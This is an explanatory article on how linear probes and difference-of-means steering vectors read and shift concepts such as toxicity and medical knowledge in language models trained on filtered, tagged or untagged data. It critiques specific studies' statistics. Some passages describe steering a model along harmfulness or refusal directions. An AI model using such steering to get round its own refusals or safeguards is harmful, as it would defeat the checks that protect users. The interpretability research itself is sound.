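# Linear probes and activation steering on flagged concepts in tag-conditioned and filtered language models

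## What are filtered and tagged models, and what do probes and steering vectors measure?

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when developers train it to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. Developers do not want the model to reproduce some of this text, such as insults, threats and hate speech. They can delete this material before training, leave it in unmarked, or leave it in with a tag that identifies it. Their choice affects both what the model writes and what it stores. Researchers study what it stores with linear probes and steering vectors. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers the model computes while processing it. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to the model's computation to change its output.

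### One post through three pipelines

Flagged content is pretraining text that a classifier or a rule has marked as undesirable. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score the toxicity of samples in a 339-billion-token corpus on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted samples that scored 0.5 or higher as toxic, which was 4.14% of the total. An anonymous forum post that insults an ethnic group and scores 0.8, for example, would be flagged.

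To build a *filtered model*, developers remove the post, along with everything else the classifier flagged, and pretrain on what remains. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, call filtering toxic text a common practice, and developers still do it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists removing "not safe for work" material among the steps in preparing that model's corpus. Filtering leaves less text to train on, so a fair comparison has to make up the difference. Prabhumoye's team added fresh non-toxic samples, while Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, repeated the surviving documents until the token count matched. Filters can also work on single tokens instead of whole documents, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares the two approaches. Because filters are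 imperfect, a filtered model has usually still seen a little flagged text. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, point to earlier evidence that harmful examples survive even in web corpora selected for educational quality.

An *untagged model* trains on the unaltered post, so only the post's own words distinguish it from a recipe or a news story.

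A *tagged model* (some researchers write "tag-conditioned") trains on the same post with a marker attached. The marker can take several forms:

- A control token is a special vocabulary item with no other use; Korbak's team put one meaning "good" or "bad" in front of each sentence.
- A written label is ordinary language, such as "This is a toxic post. Post:", which Prabhumoye's team placed before flagged samples.
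- A source address identifies where the text came from, as when Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, began each document with a line like "URL: en.wikipedia.org".
- Scattered tokens sit inside the text: Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, inserted a warning token at random positions amounting to 5% of the length of each unsafe passage, and never in safe text.

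When a user or researcher puts the marker for flagged content into a tagged model's input, the model's resulting behaviour is its *tagged mode*.

### The training objective with and without a tag

Write a document as tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$, and write $x_{<t}$ for everything before position $t$. Untagged pretraining minimises the next-token loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. Filtering keeps this formula and sets the contribution of flagged documents to zero. Tagging adds a condition:

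$$L_{\text{tag}} = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \text{tag}).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of the training texts containing a certain opening phrase is flagged. Flagged texts continue with an insult half the time, and unflagged texts do so 2% of the time. An untagged model that fits these data perfectly produces an insult with probability 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 6.8%. A filtered model does so with probability 2%, and a tagged model with probability 50% after the toxic marker and 2% after the non-toxic one. The filtered model and the tagged model under a non-toxic marker therefore produce insults at the same rate, but only the tagged model has had to learn how flagged texts continue. *Retained knowledge* is such information stored in the weights, whether or not the model shows it by default, and examining output alone can miss it.

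How a tagged model behaves without any marker depends on details of its training. Gao's team trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model only on documents with addresses. Tested without addresses, it scored 28.8% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, compared with 42.7% for a normally trained model. To remedy this, they dropped the addresses for the last 10% of training. Korbak's team left 1% of sentences unmarked, and Prabhumoye's team left about a tenth of the toxic samples unmarked. These choices matter for probing because a tagged model that was rarely trained on unmarked text may produce odd activations on it for reasons unrelated to toxicity.

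Developers also have to decide whether to train the model to predict the marker. Gao's team computed the loss only on document tokens. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained with a written line of metadata before each example. Its developers included that line in the loss at first, then excluded it at a later stage. Maini's team trained the model to predict the warning token like any other token. The marker's position determines what the model learns from predicting it. If the marker is at the start of a document, no text precedes it, so the model can learn only how common flagged documents are. If it is in the middle, it follows text that is already toxic or harmless, and the model has to distinguish the two to predict the marker well.

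No published study appears to train matched filtered, tagged and untagged models and then both probe and steer all three. The evidence comes in pieces:

| Study | Models trained | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | Filtered, tagged and untagged, 124 million parameters | Outputs and benchmark scores |
| Prabhumoye and colleagues | Filtered, tagged and untagged, 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters | Outputs and benchmark scores |
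| Sam and colleagues | Filtered, and tagged with rewritten and refusal texts mixed in, 1.7 billion parameters | Outputs and linear probes |
| Li and colleagues | Nearly filtered and untagged, 1 billion parameters, with tagged models as a baseline | Probes and steering on the nearly filtered and untagged models; outputs on all |

More matched models are becoming available. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes an untagged model and a filtered model at both 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, and the filtered models' training data excludes documents above a set harm score. Less is known about tags. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports layer-by-layer probing for topic, quality and authorship, but still describes the understanding of how metadata shapes a model's internal representations as limited.

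### Activations, the residual stream and attention heads

A model's weights stay fixed after training, but its *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes from an input, change with every text. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains how a transformer, the standard design for language models, produces them.

The model first converts each token of the forum post into a vector, which is a list of perhaps a thousand or more numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two updates, one from an attention module and one from a small feed-forward network (an MLP), and adds them to the vector:

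$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention update} + \text{MLP update}.$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, a running sum called the *residual stream*. Each layer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it, so information from an early layer can persist to the end, where the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

Attention modules move information between positions. Each module has several *attention heads* working in parallel. Each head gives a weight to every position it can draw on, takes a weighted sum of information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. For example, one head might carry information about an insult near the start of the post to the post's last token. The models that Li's team trained have 24 layers with 16 heads each, so there are 384 heads in which to look for toxicity.

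A researcher has to choose a layer, a component and a token position before measuring anything. The last token is a common choice because only that position can draw on the whole post in a model that processes text from left to right.

### The linear probe

Let $h$ be the activation vector for one text at the chosen place. A linear probe is a logistic classifier on that vector:

$$p(\text{flagged} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

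The probe multiplies each number in $h$ by the corresponding weight in $w$, sums the products, adds a constant $b$, and converts the total to a probability. Researchers fit only $w$ and $b$ and leave the language model frozen. They score the probe on held-out texts because a classifier with a thousand weights can fit a small training set by chance.

Li's team recorded every attention head's activation at the last token of 8,960 short texts that people had labelled as toxic or not. They fitted one probe per head on four fifths of the texts and measured its accuracy on the rest. Sam's team fitted probes to final-layer activations on web documents that another language model had labelled safe or unsafe. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen unsafe document higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

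Such scores estimate *linear separability*, which is how well a flat boundary (a hyperplane, where $w \cdot h + b = 0$) divides the activations of flagged text from those of unflagged text. The scores depend on the labels and inputs used. If the flagged texts contain more swearing than the unflagged ones, for example, a probe can score well just by detecting swearing. In tagged models, a probe may also succeed simply because the marker is still in the input and the activations encode it, so a fair test of whether the model detects flagged text must leave the marker out.

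### The difference-of-means steering vector

To build a steering vector, researchers run the model on a set of flagged texts and a set of unflagged texts, average the activations within each set, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{flagged}} - \bar{h}_{\text{unflagged}}.$$

During generation, researchers add a multiple of the steering vector $v$ to the activation $h$ at the chosen place, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, usually at every new token. A positive strength $\alpha$ pushes the computation towards flagged text and a negative one pushes it away, without changing the weights or the prompt. The direction can also come from a probe's weights $w$, and researchers can steer a few attention heads instead of the residual stream. Inference-time intervention (ITI), for example, steers only the heads whose probes are most accurate.

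### A worked example in two dimensions

For example, if activation vectors had only two numbers, flagged texts might average (2, 1) and unflagged texts (0, 1). The steering vector would be the difference between the averages, (2, 0). Its second number is 0 because the averages match there.

A probe with weights $w = (1, 0)$ and constant $b = -1$ subtracts 1 from the first number. Its boundary is the vertical line where the first number equals 1, halfway between the averages. A text at (1.4, 3) falls on the flagged side because 1.4 − 1 is positive. The probe gives it a probability of about 0.6.

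Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of the vector (2, 0), and that multiple is called the strength. Adding the vector at strength 1 to an unflagged activation at (0, 1) moves it to (2, 1), the flagged average. At strength 0.5 it moves to (1, 1), on the boundary. Subtracting the full vector from the text at (1.4, 3) gives (−0.6, 3), which the probe classes as unflagged, and leaves the second number unchanged. Subtracting the vector three times from (2, 1) gives (−4, 1), which is so far from either group's average that later layers may handle it badly. Steering also disturbs any other feature whose direction overlaps with the first axis. Li et al. measure this overlap as entanglement.

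The probe's weights and the difference vector point the same way here only because the example is simple. Suppose instead that each number has a variance of 1 within both groups and that the two numbers have a correlation of 0.5. If each group is normally distributed, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (2, −1). The second number still carries no information about toxicity by itself, but the classifier can use it to cancel some of the noise in the first. The difference vector remains (2, 0). A good direction for detecting flagged text can therefore differ from the direction from the average unflagged activation to the average flagged one, so studies that steer with probe weights and studies that steer with means are running somewhat different experiments.

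### Decoding information and changing behaviour

A successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, but not whether the model uses that property to generate text. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that every later layer ignores the first number and uses only the second. The probe would still separate the averages, but adding (2, 0) would not change the output. Steering tests for this case directly because it changes only the activation. Barez's team define a feature as something that is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it.

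*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) includes both kinds of test, though it doesn't compare filtered and tagged models. The researchers first checked whether activations at different token positions cluster by how harmful an instruction is. They then steered the model on harmless instructions, using the direction between harmful and harmless ones. In this task, the model should answer "No" to a harmless instruction and "Certainly" to a harmful one, so if the direction carries harmfulness, steering along it should change "No" to "Certainly". This tests whether the model's answer depends on the direction, which clustering alone cannot show.

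Steering can also miss some of what a model represents. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a single direction can push a model towards or away from refusing a request, but the model may still represent refusal in other layers and components that nobody has found. Similarly, if a vector fails to make a filtered model produce toxic text, the model may still have stored information about toxic text. The researchers may have chosen the wrong layer, or the information may not lie along one straight direction.

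## Does toxic text in pretraining make toxicity easier to read from a model's activations?

A filtered model is trained on little toxic text, so it may represent toxicity less distinctly than an untagged model does. Li and colleagues tested this by pretraining models on a fixed amount of clean text plus varying amounts of toxic text. Linear probes read toxicity slightly better from the model trained on the most toxic text than from the model trained on none, by about one percentage point on average. This result is consistent with several explanations. The team's explanation starts from a toy model in which they could set exactly how often each pattern occurred.

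### Twelve patterns in four dimensions

A language model's activations have far fewer dimensions than text has features. The superposition hypothesis holds that models therefore learn to represent many features in overlapping directions. Li and colleagues build on this hypothesis to ask whether rare features overlap with others more than common ones do.

Their toy data came from three Markov chains, which are rules for choosing the next symbol from the current one. Each chain cycled through the same four symbols in a different order. One might repeat A, B, C, D and another A, C, B, D, so the symbol after B depends on which chain produced the sequence. Each chain yields four distinct sequences, and the team counted each of the twelve as a feature. They trained a transformer with four layers and a residual stream of four numbers, which forces the twelve features to overlap. They made one chain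 rarer than the other two, varied how much data it supplied, and trained ten models with different random seeds on each mixture.

To measure the overlap, let $v_i$ be a vector of length 1 that points along the direction of feature $i$. The entanglement of feature $i$ is

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

For vectors of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. An entanglement of 0 means that the feature is at right angles to every other feature, and 1 means that it lies on the same line as at least one of them. The measure uses the absolute value because opposite directions overlap as fully as identical ones, since moving along one moves away from the other. The team took the directions from the weights of linear probes trained to recognise each sequence together with its last symbol, and averaged over the possible last symbols.

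Twelve directions cannot all lie at right angles in four dimensions. A result called the Welch bound gives the least overlap they can have. For $N$ vectors of length 1 in $M$ dimensions, the squares of all $N^2$ dot products add up to at least $N^2/M$, which here is 144/4, or 36. Each vector's product with itself contributes 1, or 12 in total, and that leaves at least 24 to share among the 132 ordered pairs of different vectors. The mean squared overlap is therefore at least 24/132, about 0.18, and the square root of that is 0.43. In general,

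$$\max_i E_i \geq \sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}.$$

Li and colleagues treat 0.43 as a floor for the average entanglement in their toy model. Strictly, the formula gives a floor for the largest value, although the same sum gives the same floor for the root-mean-square. Twelve directions in real four-dimensional space can't reach this floor, because every pair would have to meet at the same angle, and at most six lines can do so. However, they can be arranged so that all twelve features have an entanglement of 0.5.

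The trained models ended up well above both numbers, with entanglement around 0.8 for the common features. The rare chain's features were more entangled when that chain supplied little data, and their entanglement fell sharply towards the common features' level as its share grew. Rarity therefore made overlap worse in this setting. The experiment doesn't show that an abundant feature gets a cleaner direction than its neighbours, since the rare chain's features only caught up with the common ones.

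Giving one feature more room can also increase the entanglement of the others. Three lines spaced evenly in a plane meet at 60 degrees, so each has an entanglement of 0.5. If one line is instead vertical and the other two lie 15 degrees either side of the horizontal, the vertical line's entanglement drops to 0.26, but that of the other two rises to 0.87.

### Side effects of moving along an entangled direction

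Entanglement determines how much steering along one feature disturbs another. If $v_{\text{tox}}$ is the toxicity direction and $v_o$ the direction of another feature, such as political subject matter, then adding $2v_{\text{tox}}$ gives

$$(h + 2v_{\text{tox}}) \cdot v_o = h \cdot v_o + 2\,(v_{\text{tox}} \cdot v_o).$$

If the toxicity direction and the political direction $v_o$ have a cosine of 0.8, shifting an activation by 2 along the toxicity direction also moves it by 1.6 along $v_o$. With a cosine of 0.1, the same shift moves it by only 0.2 along $v_o$. If later layers read political content by projecting onto $v_o$, steering the model with the higher cosine to be less toxic will probably also make its output change subject or lose coherence. The other model's output is more likely to stay on subject.

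Entanglement measures only a direction's largest overlap with another feature, not how many features it overlaps with. A toxicity direction with a cosine of 0.3 to fifty other features has an entanglement of 0.3, the same as a direction with that cosine to just one, but steering along the first would disturb all fifty features.

### Olmo-1B with and without 4chan

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with published data and code. Their clean text was C4, a filtered scrape of the web, and their toxic text came from the anonymous forum 4chan. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), which uses part of the same 4chan corpus, describes it as the text of about four million discussions from /pol/, a board notorious for racist, sexist and obscene posts.

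The team kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, which increased the total training text from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Holding C4 constant rules out the possibility that toxic text hurts or helps only by displacing clean text. They trained each mixture twice, with different random seeds. They went as high as 25% so that the most useful proportion would fall within the range, but they advise against using that much in practice.

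The model trained without 4chan data stands in for a filtered model, and the others are untagged models. C4 still contains some toxic text, so the contrast between the models is a little weaker than one would expect from the percentages. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier audit that found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit material in C4 even after filtering.

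The researchers first gave each model four worked examples and asked it whether a text was toxic, "yes" or "no". Accuracy on ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about 13 demographic groups, rose consistently with the share of 4chan text in the pretraining data. Accuracy depends on how well the model follows the question format as well as on how it represents toxicity, so they then used probes.

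The 8,960 labelled texts they used to probe each attention head also came from ToxiGen, with 7,168 for fitting the probe and 1,792 for checking it. If the 16 heads in a layer split the model's 1,024 hidden dimensions evenly, as is usual, each probe has only 64 inputs and so has little capacity to memorise the texts it was fitted on.

They compared the probes on two of the mixtures, 0% and 25%. Average accuracy was higher in the model trained with 4chan (p = 0.0002), with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.67 to 1.18. The paper gives no unit for the interval, but it must be percentage points, because accuracies written as fractions can't differ by more than 1. At the middle of the interval, about 0.9 points, the average head's probe classified about 17 more of the 1,792 held-out texts correctly.

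Li and colleagues emphasize the shape of the accuracy distribution more than its average. The model trained with 4chan had more heads at the high end of the range. Many heads in any model are unrelated to toxicity, so averaging over all of them dilutes an improvement in the few that matter. The high end also matters most for inference-time intervention, since the team later steered only 30 of the 384 heads. However, they report the larger group of high-accuracy heads only as an observation and did not test it separately.

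The team also checked which tokens lie near the toxicity direction. A language model has an output vector for each token in its vocabulary, and a token becomes more likely as the final residual stream points more towards its vector. The team trained new probes on the residual stream, using a public set of comments labelled for toxicity. For each model, they took the probe from the most accurate layer and listed the 50 tokens whose output vectors were closest to its direction. About 6 of the 50 were toxic for the C4-only model, and about 11 for the model trained with 4chan.

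This is weak evidence, because a gap of 6 to 11 out of 50 could easily arise by chance and the count involves judgement. The first list includes "hate" and "fool", and the second includes "stupid" and "worst", but both consist largely of fragments and unrelated words, such as "WorldCat" in the first and "helm" in the second. Both also contain names of groups ("Gay" in one, "Jews" in the other), which are toxic only in some contexts.

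A model does not need extra toxic text to have a usable toxicity direction. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes a linear toxicity probe on the last layer of GPT-2, which was not deliberately trained on toxic posts. The paper then searches the model's MLP layers for weight vectors that point the same way as the probe, to find the ones that promote toxic output. The Olmo experiment is therefore about how much clearer extra toxic text makes the direction.

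### Statistical weight of the probe result

The small p-value makes the gain look more secure than it is. A test across heads treats each model's 384 accuracies as independent measurements, although they are closely related. All the heads come from one training run, heads in the same layer read the same residual stream, and later heads read what earlier heads have added to it. Every probe also uses the same pool of 8,960 texts, so an unusually easy or hard validation text can shift the accuracies of many heads at once. For a head whose probe is right 70% of the time, sampling 1,792 texts gives a standard error of about 1.1 points, slightly more than the gain itself. Averaging over heads reduces that error, but by much less than if the heads were independent.

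The claim is about the effect of pretraining data, so the sample size is the number of training runs, and there were only two per mixture. Li and colleagues describe the probe comparison as one between two models, which may mean they probed a single run of each mixture. Even if they probed all four runs, there are only six ways to choose two runs from four, so both toxic runs would beat both clean runs by chance one time in six. They don't report how much average probe accuracy differs between two runs on the same mixture. If changing the seed alone can move it by half a point, a gain of 0.9 points is weak evidence that the toxic data helped.

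The published confidence interval and p-value also seem inconsistent. For an ordinary t-test, an interval of 0.67 to 1.18 implies a standard error of about 0.13. A gain of 0.9 would then be seven standard errors from zero, and its p-value would be many orders of magnitude below the published 0.0002. The two figures presumably come from different procedures, but the paper does not name either.

The team also did not report probe accuracy for the mixtures in between. A steady rise from 5% to 25% would be much harder to attribute to a lucky run. Results for these mixtures would also show whether probes already improve at the 10% mixture, where the same models were easiest to steer away from toxicity.

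### More text or more toxic text

The model with 25% 4chan trained on 5.6 billion more tokens than the C4-only model, an increase of 28%. Longer training tends to improve a model's representations of many things, so some of the gain could come from extra text of any kind. Li and colleagues compared models at equal token counts only on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Accuracy was 31.2% with no toxic text, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. They could compare the probes at equal token counts using the same method and checkpoints like the ones they already had.

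An earlier experiment gives some reason to think that toxic content matters beyond sheer volume. Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections from C4 and from the Pile, a collection of 22 text sources. They scored documents for toxicity from 0 to 1 with the Perspective API, an automated classifier, and removed those above a threshold. They also tried removing only the least toxic documents. They then fine-tuned each model to identify toxic text and tested it on four benchmarks, including ToxiGen and the fourth round of DynaHate, an adversarial hate-speech dataset.

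| Pretraining data | Share of documents kept | ToxiGen score | DynaHate round 4 score | Average change over four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, least toxic removed | 92.2% | 91.4 | 85.7 | +1.4% |
| C4, unfiltered | 100% | 91.1 | 84.2 | 0 |
| C4, toxicity above 0.5 removed | 75.8% | 90.5 | 81.9 | −1.8% |
| C4, toxicity above 0.3 removed | 60.8% | 90.2 | 75.6 | −5.2% |
| The Pile, unfiltered | 100% | 90.8 | 84.1 | 0 |
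| The Pile, toxicity above 0.5 removed | 80.7% | 90.4 | 82.8 | −1.6% |
| The Pile, code and mathematics removed | 80.9% | 91.2 | 84.5 | +0.2% |

Stricter toxicity filters made the models worse at identifying toxic text, while removing the documents that were least toxic made them better. Filtering also shrinks the training set, but that is unlikely to explain the whole decline. In the last two rows, removing toxic documents and removing code each cut the Pile by about a fifth, but only removing toxic documents lowered the scores. The comparison is imperfect because code differs from ordinary prose. Quality filters also shrink the training set, yet they improved toxicity identification by about 2%, and it was still improving when the filter had removed more than half of C4.

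These scores come from fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, so unlike probe scores, they measure how well a model can learn to classify toxic text from labelled examples. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost, so gaps of a point or less could be noise. The 8.6-point drop on DynaHate is less likely to be noise.

That drop also affects how to interpret the small gain in Olmo. The strictest C4 filter lowered the ToxiGen score by only 0.9 points, so ToxiGen may be insensitive to what toxic pretraining adds. Li's team measured all their probe accuracies on ToxiGen, and the difference between their two models might have been larger on adversarial examples.

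### Toxicity, forum style and subject matter

Besides being more toxic than C4 text, 4chan posts are short, conversational, full of slang and mostly about politics. A model trained on them learns all of these traits at once, and any of them could explain why a toxicity probe works better.

The test set partly answers this objection. ToxiGen's statements, both benign and hateful, come from a language model and don't read like forum posts, so recognising 4chan slang would do little to separate them. Subject matter is harder to rule out as an explanation. ToxiGen's toxic statements are about demographic groups, including ethnic and sexual minorities, and people on /pol/ often write about such groups. A model trained on many such posts may represent any statement about these groups in finer detail, whether hostile or friendly. Its probes would then improve on ToxiGen even if the model did not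 represent toxicity in general any better. Probing both models on toxic texts that mention no group, such as insults between two gamers, would help show whether the improvement extends beyond statements about these groups.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes three standard ways to check whether a probe relies on surface features, but doesn't run them and relies on a different test instead. Leave-lexeme-out splits keep certain words out of the training texts and test the probe on texts that contain them. Paraphrase transfer tests the probe on reworded texts. An adversarial lexical swap exchanges telltale words to test whether the probe responds to the words or the meaning. Li and colleagues report only a random split, so a word that signals toxicity in ToxiGen could appear in both the training and test texts.

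Those checks apply to the probe. Finding out which property of 4chan text makes toxicity easier to read would require changing the pretraining text. *Generative Data Refinement* describes a suitable replacement, made by having a language model rewrite messages from 100,000 /pol/ threads to remove toxicity and keep useful information. The rewritten messages had lower Perspective API toxicity scores than ordinary synthetic conversations. Pretraining one model on the original posts and another on the rewritten ones would hold the subject matter roughly constant, and also the number of tokens if both sets were cut to the same length, but some of the style would still differ.

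No replication of the Olmo probe comparison seems to have appeared by October 2026. Later work has probed models filtered for other subjects, including medicine, but these studies differ from the Olmo comparison in both the concept and the models. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a benchmark of filtering strategies, cites Longpre and colleagues' finding on toxicity classification and criticizes the tendency of critical studies of filtering to examine particular datasets instead of the strategies themselves. The Olmo result has the same limitation because it concerns one clean corpus and one forum.

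### Probe accuracy as evidence about entanglement

Li and colleagues state in their abstract that toxicity has a "less entangled linear representation" in Olmo as the share of toxic data grows. But they measured entanglement only in the toy model. In Olmo they measured probe accuracy, which can be high even when entanglement is high, or low even when entanglement is low.

A probe's accuracy can rise even if the angles between feature directions, and therefore entanglement, stay the same. For example, if toxic and non-toxic activations differ on average by 1 along the toxicity direction, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1, the best probe is right 69% of the time. If further training doubles that difference without changing the direction or the noise, accuracy rises to 84%.

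A probe can also be perfectly accurate when entanglement is high. Suppose toxicity points along (1, 0) and anger along (0.8, 0.6), which gives a cosine of 0.8. A calm, harmless text sits at (0, 0), a toxic one at (1, 0), an angry one at (0.8, 0.6), and one that is both at (1.8, 0.6). A probe with weights (0.6, −0.8) separates toxic from non-toxic texts perfectly, scoring both toxic texts 0.6 and the other two 0, because its second weight cancels anger's contribution. The matching probe for anger has weights (0, 1). The cosine between the two probes is −0.8, so the entanglement is 0.8 whether computed from the features or the probes.

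The toy model is also more crowded than Olmo. Its twelve features must overlap heavily because they share four dimensions, whereas for ten thousand features in Olmo's 1,024 dimensions, the Welch bound on the largest overlap is only about 0.03. Li and colleagues note that the number of features in a real model is hard to estimate, but lack of room would not by itself force the toxicity direction close to any other. A large overlap in Olmo would more likely arise because two things occur together in the training text. More 4chan data could then increase entanglement, since it contains many examples in which abuse, politics and ethnic groups appear together. "Jew" and "Jews" are among the tokens nearest to the toxicity direction, which is as consistent with this possibility as with a richer concept of toxicity.

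Researchers could measure entanglement in Olmo directly and fairly easily by training probes for several neighbouring concepts, such as anger, profanity, politics and mentions of particular groups, and comparing their cosines with the toxicity probe across the six mixtures. The highest cosine among these concepts would be a lower limit on the maximum across all concepts. Until someone does this, the higher probe accuracy is consistent with the entanglement explanation but doesn't establish it. The side effects of steering the same models provide indirect evidence about entanglement.

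### How often a fact occurs and whether it becomes linear

Research on factual knowledge supports the broader idea that a model needs enough examples of something before it represents it linearly. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations such as which instrument a musician plays or which city is a country's capital. They used two sizes of OLMo and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, all of which were already trained and had searchable training data.

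In a prompt like "Miles Davis plays the", the model computes one vector $s$ for the subject and a later vector $o$ from which it predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear layers lie between the two. The researchers asked whether a single linear map could replace them for every musician in the set:

$$o \approx W s + b.$$

They estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples per relation, by averaging how the model's output vector responds to small changes in the subject vector. To test the map, they used it to calculate an edit to the Miles Davis vector that should make the model predict "guitar", then checked whether the prediction changed. The share of successful edits is the map's causality score. Like steering and unlike probing, this test intervenes on the model's computation.

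The team then counted how often each subject and object occurred in the same training sequence, searching roughly two trillion tokens for about ten thousand terms. Across relations and training checkpoints, this count had a correlation of 0.82 with the causality score, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. This held whether the model reached that count early or late in training.

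These results and the Olmo experiment with 4chan both show more linear structure where the relevant text was more common, and each study partly makes up for the other's limits. Merullo and colleagues had exact counts for many relations but could not change the training data, and they decline to make causal claims because retraining would cost too much. Li and colleagues changed the data in the Olmo experiment, but only for one concept.

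The thresholds don't transfer directly to toxicity. A relation maps between many pairs of words, while toxicity is a single property that takes countless forms, so nobody can count its occurrences by searching for two terms. The correlation was weaker even for looser relations, at 0.42 across eight commonsense ones such as the outside colour of a fruit. If the thresholds did apply, a lightly filtered model would probably already be past them. Assuming 500 tokens per document, the C4 in the Olmo experiment would amount to about 40 million documents, and if one in ten thousand were hateful, that would supply 4,000 examples. A small gain from adding 4chan would be consistent with this, since the extra posts would be refining a direction that had already formed.

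Merullo and colleagues also used a model's linear maps to estimate how often a term had occurred in its training data. They fitted the estimator on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J. There, 65% of its estimates for objects fell within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% for an estimator based on the model's output probabilities. In principle, a similar method could help outsiders judge whether a developer had filtered a subject from a model's training data, though no one has shown that it works for toxicity.

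Their exceptions are especially relevant to filtered models. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B gave the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the linear map for that relation had a causality score of only 44%. Stars and their constellations had occurred together just 21 times on average. The model had evidently stored the facts in a form the linear method mostly missed, so a weak linear signal for a rare subject does not mean the model has learned little about it.

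## What can a probe still read when the flagged text was filtered out?

Developers also filter out technical knowledge they consider dangerous, and probe results there differ from those for toxicity. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from pretraining data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Linear probes separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in an unfiltered one. They were much worse at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another in models filtered token by token.

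The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected for educational value. None used tags, so the comparison is between filtered and untagged models.

### Deleting documents, masking tokens and removing tokens

Suppose a travel blog contains the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter, and then we drove home", and a classifier flags "inserted the catheter" as medical. *Document filtering* deletes whole pages that are mainly about medicine, so it would probably keep the blog, including the flagged phrase.

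*Loss masking* keeps the page but doesn't train the model to predict the flagged tokens. If $m_t$ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The model still reads "catheter" when it predicts "and then we drove home", so training can still adjust how it processes the word. *Token removal* prevents this by also replacing each flagged token in the input with a placeholder, so the model never reads the word in a medical passage unless the classifier misses it.

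Document filtering discards a lot of non-medical text and leaves many medical words in place. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token.

Rathi and Radford labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of them interpretable. They took about 600 medical features from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. To capture whole phrases, they extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the features. Running this over an entire pretraining corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a linear probe on a smaller model to reproduce the labels and used that probe to filter out the medical text.

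### How much medical ability the models lost

Probes still worked on the filtered models even though these models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the most closely related subject, and had no visible effect on less related subjects.

Rathi and Radford also expressed the loss as a compute slowdown. They trained unfiltered models of several sizes and worked out how much computation such a model needs to reach a given loss on medical text. If a filtered model trained with compute $C_f$ has the same medical loss as an unfiltered model trained with compute $C_b$, the slowdown is

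$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b}.$$

At 1.8 billion parameters, the compute slowdown was about 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. If training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. The largest token-removal model would then predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the largest document-filtered model about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million.

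The models' written answers were also much worse. The paper reports a tenfold drop in correctness in one place and up to a twentyfold drop in another. When asked how adults get botulism, the loss-masking model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the token-removal model wrote that a cold is "characterized by a lack of heat", using the everyday meaning of "cold" instead of the medical one.

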